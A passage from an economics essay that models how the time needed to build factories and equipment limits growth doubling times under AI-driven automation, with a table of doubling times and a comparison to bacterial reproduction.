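The last factor appears because equipment entering use today was made by the smaller stock that existed $\tau$ years ago. The table gives the resulting doubling times. Its first row uses $m = 0.5$, as in the earlier example of a sixfold jump in output.

| New equipment made per year, compared with the stock | No building time | 3 months to build | 2 years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
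| half | 17 months | 19 months | 29 months |
| 5 times | 7 weeks | 3 months | 10 months |
| 50 times | 5 days | 5 weeks | 5 months |

If equipment takes two years to build, an economy whose factories become 100 times as productive doubles only about six times as fast. Building time matters little when growth is slow, so ordinary growth models can leave it out, but it becomes the main constraint once output doubles within a year or so.

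Physics allows much faster reproduction than this. Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes, using little more than sugar and a few minerals. But bacteria don't have to make computer chips or power stations, and a large modern chip factory takes years to build. AI could shorten that time with better designs and round-the-clock robotic construction, but some steps, such as letting concrete harden or testing a new machine, would be hard to speed up. Output could grow by well over 30% a year even if factories took two years to build. For it to double every few weeks, companies would have to build whole factories in weeks.
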